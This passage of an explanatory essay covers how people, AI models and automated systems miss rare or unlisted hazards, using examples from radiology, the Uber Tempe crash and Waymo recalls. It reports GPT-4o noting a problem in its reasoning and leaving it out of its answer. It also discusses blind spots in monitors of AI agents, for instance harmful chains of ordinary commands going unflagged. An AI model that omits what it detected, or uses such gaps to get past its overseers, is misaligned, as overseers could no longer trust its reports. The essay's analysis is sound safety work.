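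Yan and colleagues also had the models write their reasoning and their final answer in separate sections. GPT-4o's reasoning identified the problem in 40.9 per cent of cases, but its final answer did so in only 17.7 per cent. This is fairly direct evidence that a model can detect a problem and then leave it out of its answer. However, these problems were faults in the request itself, while the dangers in Shin's study were unrelated to the request.

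Posit (2026), a company that makes data-analysis software, reached a different conclusion. Its test takes a model through an ordinary data analysis and then asks for a plot that contains a subtle oddity, such as the readings of a stuck sensor. The model earns a full point for mentioning the oddity unprompted, and half a point for mentioning it only when the user asks what it sees. The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 16 per cent. Since every mention earned at least half a point, they failed to mention at least 68 per cent of the oddities even after the user asked what they saw.

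When Posit made the oddities more obvious, models usually mentioned them without prompting. Posit therefore blames the models' vision rather than a reluctance to report. Its requests were also much less narrow than Shin's, so the two results can both be right. A narrow request can make a model leave out something obvious, but a model may not mention something subtle even when the request is open. The models were also less likely to notice an oddity if they had added an unrequested fitted line to the plot.

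Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MixRea*, also describe their results as inattentional blindness. They tested 21 language models on multiple-choice questions about short stories, where the best answer depended on an inconspicuous detail. The models disregarded the detail in 9 to 20 per cent of cases. But the instructions asked for the answer that best fitted both the question and the story, so using the detail was part of the task. Cai and colleagues did not check whether the models could report the detail under an open instruction, and some errors may have been ordinary failures of reasoning.

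Medical benchmarks show that omissions are a common error. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tests AI systems' advice on questions that primary-care doctors sent to specialists. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which summarises the results, up to 24.6 per cent of cases had the potential for severe harm, and omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models separately for harm from what they left out and from what they said. The models' average scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 for omissions and were no higher than 0.61 for harmful statements. These figures do not show how many of the omissions came from narrow questions.

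### Where the omission happens

Counting passes uses attention that a person needs to notice the gorilla. The models are transformers, a type of network that computes a representation of every word in the description and every patch of the image, whatever the instruction is. The instruction is part of the same input and changes which words are likely to come next. After a request for a nodule work-up, the likely words concern the nodule's size and edges. An answer can therefore omit the collapsed lung even though the network has processed the sentence that mentions it.

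An experiment on the length of answers supports this account. Shin added one, two or three questions about the nodule to a neutral request for a report. The models always reported the danger without such a question but almost never did with one, and their answers shrank from an average of 1,770 characters to 189. With more questions, answers grew longer again, and Haiku's reporting rate rose from zero with one question to 88 per cent with three. If the task had competed for a limited capacity, more questions should have made reporting less likely. The OpenAI models stayed at zero even when they wrote more, so a longer answer was not enough on its own.

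*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* showed that people who deny noticing an object can still retain some information about it. They cannot look at the display again once it is gone, but a model's input stays available, so the user can ask again and get a different answer.

An AI model can fail to report a finding even when its internal activations contain information about it. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which five models answered direct questions about chest X-rays. Two of them, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, answered "no" for all 432 X-rays that showed a pneumothorax, although a linear probe could recover the pneumothorax from their activations. A narrow task cannot explain these failures, because the question named the finding.

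A language model can process its whole input but handle some parts better than others, because the instruction can change the model's attention weights. Shin measured only answers, so the narrow instruction may also have weakened the model's internal representation of the danger. Researchers could test this by training a probe to detect the danger and comparing its accuracy under the two instructions.

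Sometimes the model may not have the relevant input. An informal test, *Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025), gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a table of step counts and body-mass indices that formed a picture of a gorilla when plotted. The instruction was open-ended, and both models wrote code that drew the plot. They then described averages and correlations, apparently without examining the picture. They remarked on an artificial-looking pattern only after the tester uploaded the plot as an image, and neither recognised the gorilla. The test covered two older models with one run each, so it is little more than an anecdote, but any model that analyses data by writing code could have the same problem.

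### A second reader

Shin also tested a remedy, which was to have a second model check the first one's report. GPT-4o mini wrote a narrow report on each of 24 radiology scenarios and mentioned none of the dangers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received each report and the original description, with instructions to flag any critical finding the report had left out. It flagged the missing finding in all 24 scenarios.

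On 24 similar scenarios without a danger, the second reader raised three false alerts. It did not invent an acute finding in any of them. In one it disputed the follow-up recommended for the nodule, and in the other two it objected that the report had not stated what was normal. Such alerts would mostly take up reading time, but there could be many of them. If one scan in 100 showed a danger that the report omitted, a thousand scans would produce 10 real alerts and, at this rate, about 124 false ones.

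Sonnet itself omitted about half of the dangers when told to work up the nodule, so it succeeded as the second reader mainly because it was asked a different question. GPT-4o mini also reported nearly everything when given an open instruction, so asking it an open question might have worked as well. A separate reader is more useful when the first report has to stay narrow, or when nobody controls how users word their requests.

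Another option is to tell the model which kinds of hazard to look for. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) tested vision-language models on ordinary requests with hidden dangerous consequences. Adding a safety policy for the relevant category typically cut the rate of unrecognised risks by at least 20 per cent. With the policy, one model, Gemma-3-12B, missed only 2.9 per cent of the risks. But someone has to know the category in advance, which the second reader doesn't require because its instruction names no particular hazard.

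Shin's second reader worked from text in which the danger was already written down. Images would be harder for it, since some of the stars and discs went unreported even under the open instruction. Shin also proposes certifying AI systems by how much of what they report under an open instruction remains under a narrow one. That comparison would not detect a model that misses a danger under both. Qwen2.5-VL reported every pneumothorax as absent even when the question named it, so it might show no gap for pneumothorax, and as a second reader it would probably restore none.

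## Why rare targets are missed even by those looking for them

Even people who know what they are looking for, and have no other task, miss it more often when it seldom appears. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target. The effect can occur even if the observer sees as well as ever, because someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should require more evidence before reporting a rare target than a common one.

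### The best criterion for a rare signal

Suppose a detector's scores average two standard deviations higher when a target is present than when it is absent, so its sensitivity (d′) is 2. A score halfway between the two averages is equally probable with and without a target, and each standard deviation above that midpoint multiplies the odds of a target by about 7.4.

If half of the cases contain a target, the detector makes the fewest errors with its criterion at the midpoint. If only one case in 100 does, the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the score has to favour a target by more than 99 to 1. That takes a score 2.3 units above the midpoint. In general, if p is the prevalence, the best criterion is

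c = (1/d′) · ln[ (1 − p)/p · (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss) ]

The average score for cases with a target is only 1 unit above the midpoint, so at 1 per cent prevalence most of these cases fall below the criterion.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Targets missed | False alarms in empty cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 1.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
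| 1% | 1 | 2.30 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10 | 1.15 | 56% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 16% | 16% |

In 10,000 cases with 100 targets, a criterion at the midpoint would produce 16 misses and about 1,570 false alarms. The raised criterion produces far fewer errors, with 90 misses and 5 false alarms, but a detector that never reported a target would make only 100 errors, all of them misses. The total number of errors is therefore almost useless as a measure of how well a detector finds rare targets.

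At 1 per cent prevalence, if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the difference exactly offsets the rarity of targets. The criterion returns to the midpoint, and false alarms become more common again. Only better evidence reduces both kinds of error. If the two errors are equally bad, a detector with a d′ of 4 would miss 20 per cent of targets at the same prevalence and raise false alarms in fewer than 0.1 per cent of empty cases.

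### How much rarity costs people

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When half of the displays contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools, which is about the usual rate for such searches. They missed 16 per cent when one display in ten contained a tool, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. The false alarm rate was 0.03 per cent.

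Many laboratories have since found the same effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with rare targets to one in which about half of the trials contained a target. When targets were rare, people's criterion was higher by 1.80 standard deviations on average. Their sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which is not distinguishable from zero. The 1.80 figure may be too large, because smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts and more than half of the suitable comparisons lacked the necessary data.

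The shift was much larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, people who sort items one at a time sometimes shift the other way and start counting borderline items as targets. Caruso and colleagues therefore warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect for workplaces where people rarely get immediate feedback.

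### A higher criterion or an earlier stop

A searcher can miss a target by looking at it and deciding that the evidence is too weak, or by giving up before reaching it. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, argue that rarity affects both decisions. As targets became rarer, their observers raised their criterion for calling an item a target and answered "absent" sooner. Wolfe and Van Wert conclude that a single shift in the overall criterion cannot explain the results.

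Eye-tracking can separate the targets people never look at from those they look at but fail to report. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 32 people looked for a T or an O among 24 letters, and each target appeared on a tenth of the trials. In the ordinary version of the task, people missed 32 per cent of targets. They never looked at the target on 17.8 per cent of the trials that had one, and on about another 14 per cent they looked at it and still answered "absent". When they correctly answered that a display had no target, they had looked at only 16 or 17 of the 24 letters on average.

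The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* adds that searchers look at fewer objects as targets become rarer. But *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) disputes that stopping early explains the misses when the display keeps moving.

Early stopping alone should also lower sensitivity, because someone who has not reached the target cannot tell that display from an empty one. The stable sensitivity in the meta-analysis suggests that a raised criterion explains much of the increase in misses. This argument is weaker than it looks, because sensitivity is hard to measure when false alarms are so rare. A person who raises one false alarm in 1,000 empty displays has a d′ about 0.8 higher than someone with the same hit rate who raises one in 100, and it takes thousands of trials to tell them apart.

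Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, used false feedback to shift people's criterion for reporting a cancer. Sixty people without medical training each searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer the experimenters had pasted in. After each block, one group read that they were missing about 40 per cent of cancers and that most people miss 20 per cent, whatever their true scores. This group missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms than a group without feedback, but their sensitivity did not reliably differ. A group that read flattering scores did no better or worse than the group without feedback.

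Some misses in such experiments are slips, in which a person who has pressed "absent" dozens of times presses it again before they can stop. Kunar and colleagues let people take back their previous answer, so slips are unlikely to explain the difference.

People's initial expectations also affect how long they search. In *Great expectations* (2021), two groups did the same search, but only one group's instructions suggested that some displays might contain no target. That group gave up sooner, and without feedback the difference lasted throughout the experiment. Payment can have the opposite effect, as the formula implies. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reports that higher rewards for rare targets helped people detect them, although prevalence had the stronger influence when the two conflicted.

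### Mammograms and baggage

Missing a cancer does far more harm than giving a healthy patient a second look, so radiologists have good reason to keep their criterion low. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether rarity still affects them. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3 to about 1 per cent, and no radiologist reported noticing the additions. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer.

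The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 per cent in the laboratory. They also recommended further tests for fewer of the healthy patients in the clinic, 20 per cent against 27, though this difference could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the missed cancers were visible to at least some experts.

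These rates imply that the criterion rose from −0.28 in the laboratory to 0.16 in the clinic. If the radiologists had treated misses and false alarms as equally bad, the formula would put their clinical criterion above 3. A criterion of 0.16 suggests that they acted as if missing a cancer were roughly 80 times as bad as recalling a healthy patient if they expected cancer in 1 per cent of cases, or 270 times as bad if they expected it in 0.3 per cent. This estimate is rough, because the inserted cases may have been harder than usual and the calculation treats 14 people as one observer. But it shows that experts can treat missing a cancer as much worse than a false alarm and still miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare.

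The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study, and a false alarm did not lead to a biopsy. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which would have reduced misses there. They add that an experiment varying only prevalence is practically impossible, because radiologists would immediately notice if half of their patients had cancer.

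*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports the same effect in airport staff. A much larger dataset comes from a mobile game in which players search X-rayed bags for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of items from the 30 kinds that each appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. The very rare items were different objects from the common ones, so some of this gap may be because they were harder to recognise.

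Players could encounter many illegal items and still miss the rare kinds. Mitroff and Biggs, who analysed the data in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, see a parallel in mammography. Cancer appears in about 0.5 per cent of screening cases, but one sign of it, a distortion of the breast's normal structure, appears in fewer than 0.05 per cent. How often radiologists encounter cancer may therefore be a poor guide to how often they will miss this sign.

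### When a hard search suddenly becomes easy

People can also miss a target that is neither rare nor hard to see, because earlier searches have led them to look in the wrong way. In the search for an O among Cs, people became inefficient when the gaps in the Cs suddenly widened, even though this made the task easier. *A salient, expected target in an unexpected setting can produce inattentional blindness* (Ernst, Horstmann and colleagues, 2025) reports how often people missed the O altogether when they saw each display only briefly.

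The 25 observers missed 37 per cent of the targets in the hard searches. On the first trial with wider gaps, nine of them (36 per cent) still answered that the O was absent. On later trials with the same gaps, they missed 5 per cent of the targets.

Early stopping cannot explain the nine misses, because the display disappeared before anyone could have searched longer. A raised criterion is also unlikely to explain them, since the O had not become rarer. Most observers had looked at an item right next to one they needed to see. Ernst and colleagues suggest that the hard searches had narrowed observers' attention to a small area around where they were looking, which is useful for checking tiny gaps but wasteful when the target is visible from further away.

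Each observer can be surprised only once, and nine misses among 25 people are compatible with a true miss rate of about 20 to 55 per cent. Ernst and colleagues also think the effect might be limited to searches in which nothing guides the eye, and ask whether it would occur if the target had a unique colour. *How Does Awareness Impact the Expression of the Expectancy Effect* (Paquette and Schmidt, 2026) describes a similar effect, in that people who expect a hard search and get an easy one can be slower and worse at directing their gaze to the target.

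### Classifiers trained on unbalanced data

The arithmetic of the criterion also applies to an image classifier. Suppose an engineer trains one to make as few errors as possible on chest X-rays, 1 per cent of which show a collapsed lung. A new X-ray has features that are 20 times as common with a collapsed lung as without one. If the classifier has learned the probabilities correctly, it puts the odds of a collapsed lung at 20 to 99, or a 17 per cent chance, and therefore labels the X-ray "normal".

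Engineers call data with a few common classes and many rare ones *long-tailed*. One standard correction, *logit adjustment*, follows from Bayes' rule, as *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains. A logit is the raw score a classifier gives to a class before converting its scores into probabilities. The correction is

adjusted score = score − ln(the class's share of the training data)

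For the X-ray, this removes the factor of 99. The odds become 20 to 1, the probability of a collapsed lung rises to 95 per cent, and the classifier now outputs "collapsed lung". With two classes, this moves the criterion by the same amount as treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

The adjusted probability is correct only where collapsed and normal lungs are equally common. In a hospital with the same mix as the training data, the probability is still 17 per cent. According to the survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021), logit adjustment minimises the average of the error rates for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. If the engineer knows how common each class will be in use, a related method can adjust the scores to that mix instead.

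*Class Instance Balanced Learning for Long-Tailed Classification* (2023) describes Balanced Softmax, which builds the correction into training. It multiplies each class's exponentiated score by the number of training examples in that class. The network therefore doesn't have to learn which classes are common, and its scores without the multiplication suit a balanced test. The paper reports that this greatly improves performance on such tests.

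Another approach is to give errors on rare classes more weight during training. *Adjusting Logit in Gaussian Form for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2023) warns that when the imbalance is extreme, large weights can make a network memorise its few rare examples and can give too much influence to examples with wrong labels. If three of ten images labelled "collapsed lung" actually show normal lungs, large weights push the network harder to label similar normal lungs as collapsed.

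One weakness of logit adjustment is that it assumes the classifier learned accurate probabilities. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that a network's real bias can differ from what the training counts suggest, and proposes estimating it from the network's predictions. But subtracting a constant from a class's score can only move the criterion, not improve sensitivity. A radiologist who has not seen a collapsed lung for months still knows what one looks like, whereas a network trained on ten examples may never have learned. If it hasn't, its sensitivity will be low until it is trained on more or better examples.

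### Rare targets and undefined ones

All the corrections described so far require someone to have named the target. If a class has no training examples, its share of the data is zero, so a correction that uses the logarithm of that share is undefined, and Balanced Softmax multiplies the class's score by zero. An engineer also cannot lower the criterion for a class that has no score.

For people, the change is more gradual. *How did I miss that?* reports a search for both particular objects and members of broad categories. People still found most of the rare category members, even though they knew only that any fruit would count, for example, and not which fruit to look for. Reminders of one target also do little to help people find another. When Becker and colleagues added extra trials that always contained the same target, people found more of that target but no more of the other, even though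 they knew they were looking for both.

If a hazard is undefined, nobody can estimate how common it is or how much harm a miss would do, so nobody can calculate the best criterion for reporting it. Lowering the criterion for known targets does not necessarily help either. A radiologist who starts to report fainter nodules will find more nodules and raise more false alarms, but has no more reason than before to report a gorilla.

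## Watching for hazards nobody specified

People who run warehouses, hospitals and driverless cars have to guard against hazards that nobody has defined. They rely on *monitors*, meaning people or programs that watch a process and raise an alarm when something is wrong. A monitor can look for hazards on a list, or it can learn what is normal and flag anything else. Only the second kind could respond to an unlisted hazard, but it fails in other ways.

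### Lists of hazards and models of normal

Suppose a camera watches a warehouse at night, and its software looks for fire, smoke and intruders. A pipe bursts and water spreads across the floor. The software has no category for water, so it either reports nothing or mislabels the reflections, for example as "fire". It may also miss a real fire, because classifiers trained to make few errors tend to miss rare targets. But each alarm specifies a hazard, so the guard knows whom to call.

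A monitor that has learned what the warehouse normally looks like might flag the water without being able to identify it. But it has the weaknesses of out-of-distribution detectors. If it flags pictures with a low probability density, it may miss a cloth over the lens, because plain pictures tend to get a high density. It may also raise an alarm every night when a moth passes the camera, yet miss an intruder dressed like the staff. And if the pipe was already dripping when the engineers recorded their examples of normal nights, the monitor has learned to treat puddles as normal.

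Neither kind measures danger, since a common event can be deadly and a very strange one harmless. One kind depends on what somebody thought of, and the other on what happened to be in the recordings.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the driving system and installed it in a Volvo. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

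The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet (107 metres) away. Its lidar, which measures distances with laser light, picked her up 0.4 seconds later. The software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", the category for unknown objects.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
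| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its label for her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was moving steadily across the road. This was like the observer of the red six of spades going back to the original odds after every glimpse.

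When a label lasted long enough, the software predicted a path from the usual goal of that kind of object. For example, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. It gave pedestrians away from a crossing no goal, so it could predict that one would cross only from her measured speed, and only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Objects it could not identify went into the category "other". It gave these no goal either, treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. The category therefore offered little protection to a pedestrian the software had failed to recognize.

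The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding the collision would have taken harder braking than the designers allowed. In such cases, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced this delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. In signal detection terms, Uber had set a high criterion for hard braking. The operator got no alert until the second was over. By then the software could no longer prevent the collision, and its designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of impact, so it planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour (63 kilometres per hour).

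People at Uber knew about the hazard. The company's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing the road outside a crossing, and their training included motorised dummies that did the same. But the software had no goal for a pedestrian who crossed outside a crossing.

### The person in the driver's seat

The last safeguard was an operator whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Her video service account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact, looked up with about one second left, and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left.

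The operator was not looking at the road, so this was not inattentional blindness. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

The NTSB also describes long distraction of this kind as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people monitor an automated system less carefully than they should, usually because it rarely fails. Studies it cites found the effect in simulated industrial plants and in air traffic control. They also found that people are worse at detecting failures when the automation fails less often, so improving the automation can make its overseer less reliable. This resembles the low-prevalence effect, although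 people overseeing automation may stop looking altogether, whereas a searcher in the laboratory at least keeps looking at the display. The operator in Tempe had completed the route 73 times with the system in control. On the first loop that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident.

Until late 2017, Uber put two people in each car. It then had one person both watch the road and note unusual events on a tablet. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these reviews found that 18 operators had broken the company's rule against using phones. It is hard to tell from that number how common phone use was, because nobody had checked a random sample.

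### Why most alarms are false

Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable. Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of dangerous events and wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal cases, which would make it an excellent detector, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 4. If one case in 10,000 is dangerous, a million cases contain 100 dangerous events and 999,900 normal cases. The monitor raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, or about 105 false alarms for each true one.

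If H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate and p the share of cases that are dangerous, then

false alarms per true alarm = F · (1 − p) / (H · p)

Catching every event would only reduce the number of false alarms per true alarm from 105 to 100. To bring that down to one, the engineers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from one normal case in 100 to about one in 10,500.

These numbers are plausible for a large fleet. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, says it provides over half a million trips a week, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). If one trip in 10,000 met a hazard that nobody had specified, the monitor above would catch about 48 of these hazards a week and raise about 5,000 false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the cars respond to an alarm. If they stopped dead each time, the false alarms would themselves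 create a hazard. Slowing slightly would delay passengers by only a few seconds, so engineers could set a much lower criterion for raising an alarm.

The company could also send the alarms to a person for checking. At two minutes each, checking the 10,094 alarms from a million cases would take about 336 hours. Fewer than one in 100 would be real. When targets were about that rare in the tool-search experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed 30 per cent of them. If the reviewer missed the same share, only about 67 of the 100 dangerous events would get a response, even though the monitor catches 95. This applies a laboratory result to a different job, so the exact figure means little, but the company cannot assume the reviewer would judge every alarm correctly.

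### Unknown obstacles in 2025 and 2026

Measured false-alarm rates for unknown objects on roads are often much higher than 1 per cent. Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026), in *AD4AD*, used computer-generated scenes to test eight anomaly detectors that assume nothing about what a hazard looks like, and concluded that such methods work well on road scenes. But real sensors produce noise and odd reflections that simulations do not fully reproduce.

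In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded real streets with a lidar and six cameras, in clear weather, cloud, rain and snow, and at night. Some scenes contained objects such as boxes, chairs, ladders and shopping trolleys on or beside the road. They trained their models on 19 familiar categories, without showing them any of these objects, and tested whether a novelty score could pick out the objects' lidar points.

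With the threshold set to catch 95 per cent of the unknown points, the best method, LIDO, also flagged 32.66 per cent of the normal ones. In a stricter test, the researchers chose the threshold on one set of scenes and applied it to another. The points LIDO flagged and the truly unknown points overlapped by only 1.07 per cent, which means that for every point it flagged correctly, it missed or wrongly flagged about 92 others. Its average score for the familiar categories also fell, from 40.99 to 22.98 out of 100, because it now called many familiar things unknown.

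The models' confidence did not reliably indicate which points were unknown. Flagging the points whose labels the model was unsure about gave an AUROC of 0.79 with one model but 0.26 with another, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The second model was usually more confident about unknown points than familiar ones. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) also notes that models tend to give false labels to areas showing unfamiliar objects.

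Extra sensors did not reliably help either. When Yan and colleagues added cameras to one of the lidar models, its score for familiar categories rose by 13.46 points in ordinary scenes, but its AUROC for unknown objects fell with all five novelty scores they tried. Results were mixed with another model. Cameras presumably help a model learn what familiar things look like, but that doesn't necessarily help it notice unfamiliar ones.

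A falsely flagged lidar point won't necessarily cause a false alarm, because a car's software can group neighbouring points and follow them over time, whereas these tests used single frames. The tests also used research models, and the software in commercial robotaxis may be considerably better. Recall documents give some idea of how robotaxis handle awkward obstacles, but not of how often the cars detect them.

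Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, had cited seven that happened between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more, the last in December 2024. Nobody was hurt. According to Carrier Management (2025), NHTSA said that several incidents it was investigating involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software detected or responded to the objects, and the form lists the cause as "not reported". The filing therefore does not establish whether the cars failed to recognise the barriers or recognised them and drove on.

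Two Waymo recalls in 2026 were for a different kind of hazard. In May, the company recalled 3,791 vehicles because they could drive into standing water on faster roads. The cars might detect the water and slow down but fail to stop, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after at least 13 had entered closed freeway construction zones, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some had driven past ramp closure signs.

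Better detection of unknown objects might not have prevented either problem. In the flood, the cars had already detected the hazard. A closed ramp consists of familiar cones, signs and tarmac, and the danger comes from their arrangement, as with a pram on a motorway. A detector that scores individual points or objects may not flag anything unusual there.

### Monitoring what AI agents do

The same two kinds of monitor can be used on an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands and using other software. One kind searches the agent's record for listed actions, such as deleting files outside its project, and the other flags behaviour that differs from earlier runs.

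A monitor that flags unusual behaviour could fail in the same ways as the warehouse camera, although the experiments on pictures do not measure how often it would. It might pass a simple, repetitive series of commands, such as deleting one file after another, and flag an honest attempt at an unusual task. It could also miss a harmful sequence of ordinary commands, because no single step would stand out. Monitoring the model's internal activations instead of its commands might not help, since unfamiliar inputs can produce activations that look familiar.

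False alarms would add up quickly, because an agent can run thousands of commands in a day. At the rates used above, a company whose agents ran a million commands a day would get about 10,000 alarms daily. But monitoring an agent has two advantages over monitoring a road. Software can often hold a command for a few seconds while another program checks it, whereas a car moving at 44 miles per hour can't stop and wait for a check. The record also remains available, so someone can reread it with a broader question, as the second reader in Shin's experiment did with radiology reports.

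Incident reports could show how often a monitor fails because nobody had listed the hazard, but only if developers stated what the monitor was set to detect and whether the records contained the behaviour it missed. The NTSB's report on Tempe provides this kind of detail for a car. It lists the available labels, the paths the software assumed for each and the limits on its braking, so a reader can see where a pedestrian away from a crossing was left out. Waymo's filing on chains and gates is not detailed enough for this. Its 2026 flood recall is more informative because it separates detecting the water from stopping for it. If a developer reports only that a system "failed to prevent" an incident, readers cannot tell whether it needed a longer list, a better detector or a different response.

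### Independent checks

A second monitor can reduce false alarms sharply if its errors are independent of the first one's. The table assumes a million cases, including 100 dangerous events, and two monitors that are each as good as the one above.

| Arrangement | Events caught | False alarms | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 95 | 9,999 | 105 |
| Two, alarm only if both flag | 90 | 100 | 1.1 |
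| Two, alarm if either flags | 99.75 | 19,898 | 199 |

If both monitors always make the same mistakes, the second catches nothing the first misses. Having several sensors does not guarantee independent errors. The car in Tempe had radar, lidar and cameras, but a single program combined their data and applied the same assumptions about pedestrians to all of it.

The Volvo's own emergency braking would have been a more independent check, because another company had designed it with its own rules. But Uber's system disabled it while driving the car. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors and no reaction from the driver. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 by slowing the car enough for the pedestrian to get past, and reduced the impact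 speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the situation with a real car and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. These tests are the best evidence for any of the remedies, but neither measured whether running both systems together would cause more unnecessary braking.

### Detecting obstacles of any kind

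Software can also track objects on the road without first classifying them. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, and to allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

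This supports the explanation of what went wrong, but it is weak evidence about other hazards because the engineers knew which crash they were trying to prevent. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but when it resumed testing, it drove on a one-mile loop at up to 25 miles per hour, down from 45. A slower car has more time to check a hazard before it needs to brake hard. The DriveOSS results suggest that false alarms would be a bigger problem on varied roads and in bad weather.

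Some engineers train detectors on artificial obstacles. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes cutting objects out of one set of photographs and pasting them at random places in street scenes. Like other training on outliers, this will probably help little with hazards that don't look much like pasted objects, such as a flooded lane.

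### Inserted targets and checks on the overseer

An employer can keep human overseers alert by occasionally inserting a fake hazard and recording whether they respond. This at least measures how many hazards of that kind they miss. It probably helps them less with other kinds of hazard, just as the extra trials in Becker and colleagues' experiment did not help people find the second target.

Uber's operators had practised with dummies that crossed the road unexpectedly, almost exactly the hazard in Tempe, but that practice could not help someone who was looking at the bottom of the console. Inserting a hazard during a normal shift might have revealed that the operator wasn't watching the road, but a camera can detect this more directly. After the crash, Uber installed one that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. It also put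 a second person back in the car. The NTSB welcomed both changes as a start but gave no figures on how much they improved attention. A gaze camera also can't detect when someone looks at a hazard without noticing it, as the radiologists did when they looked straight at the gorilla.

### Testing with hazards left out

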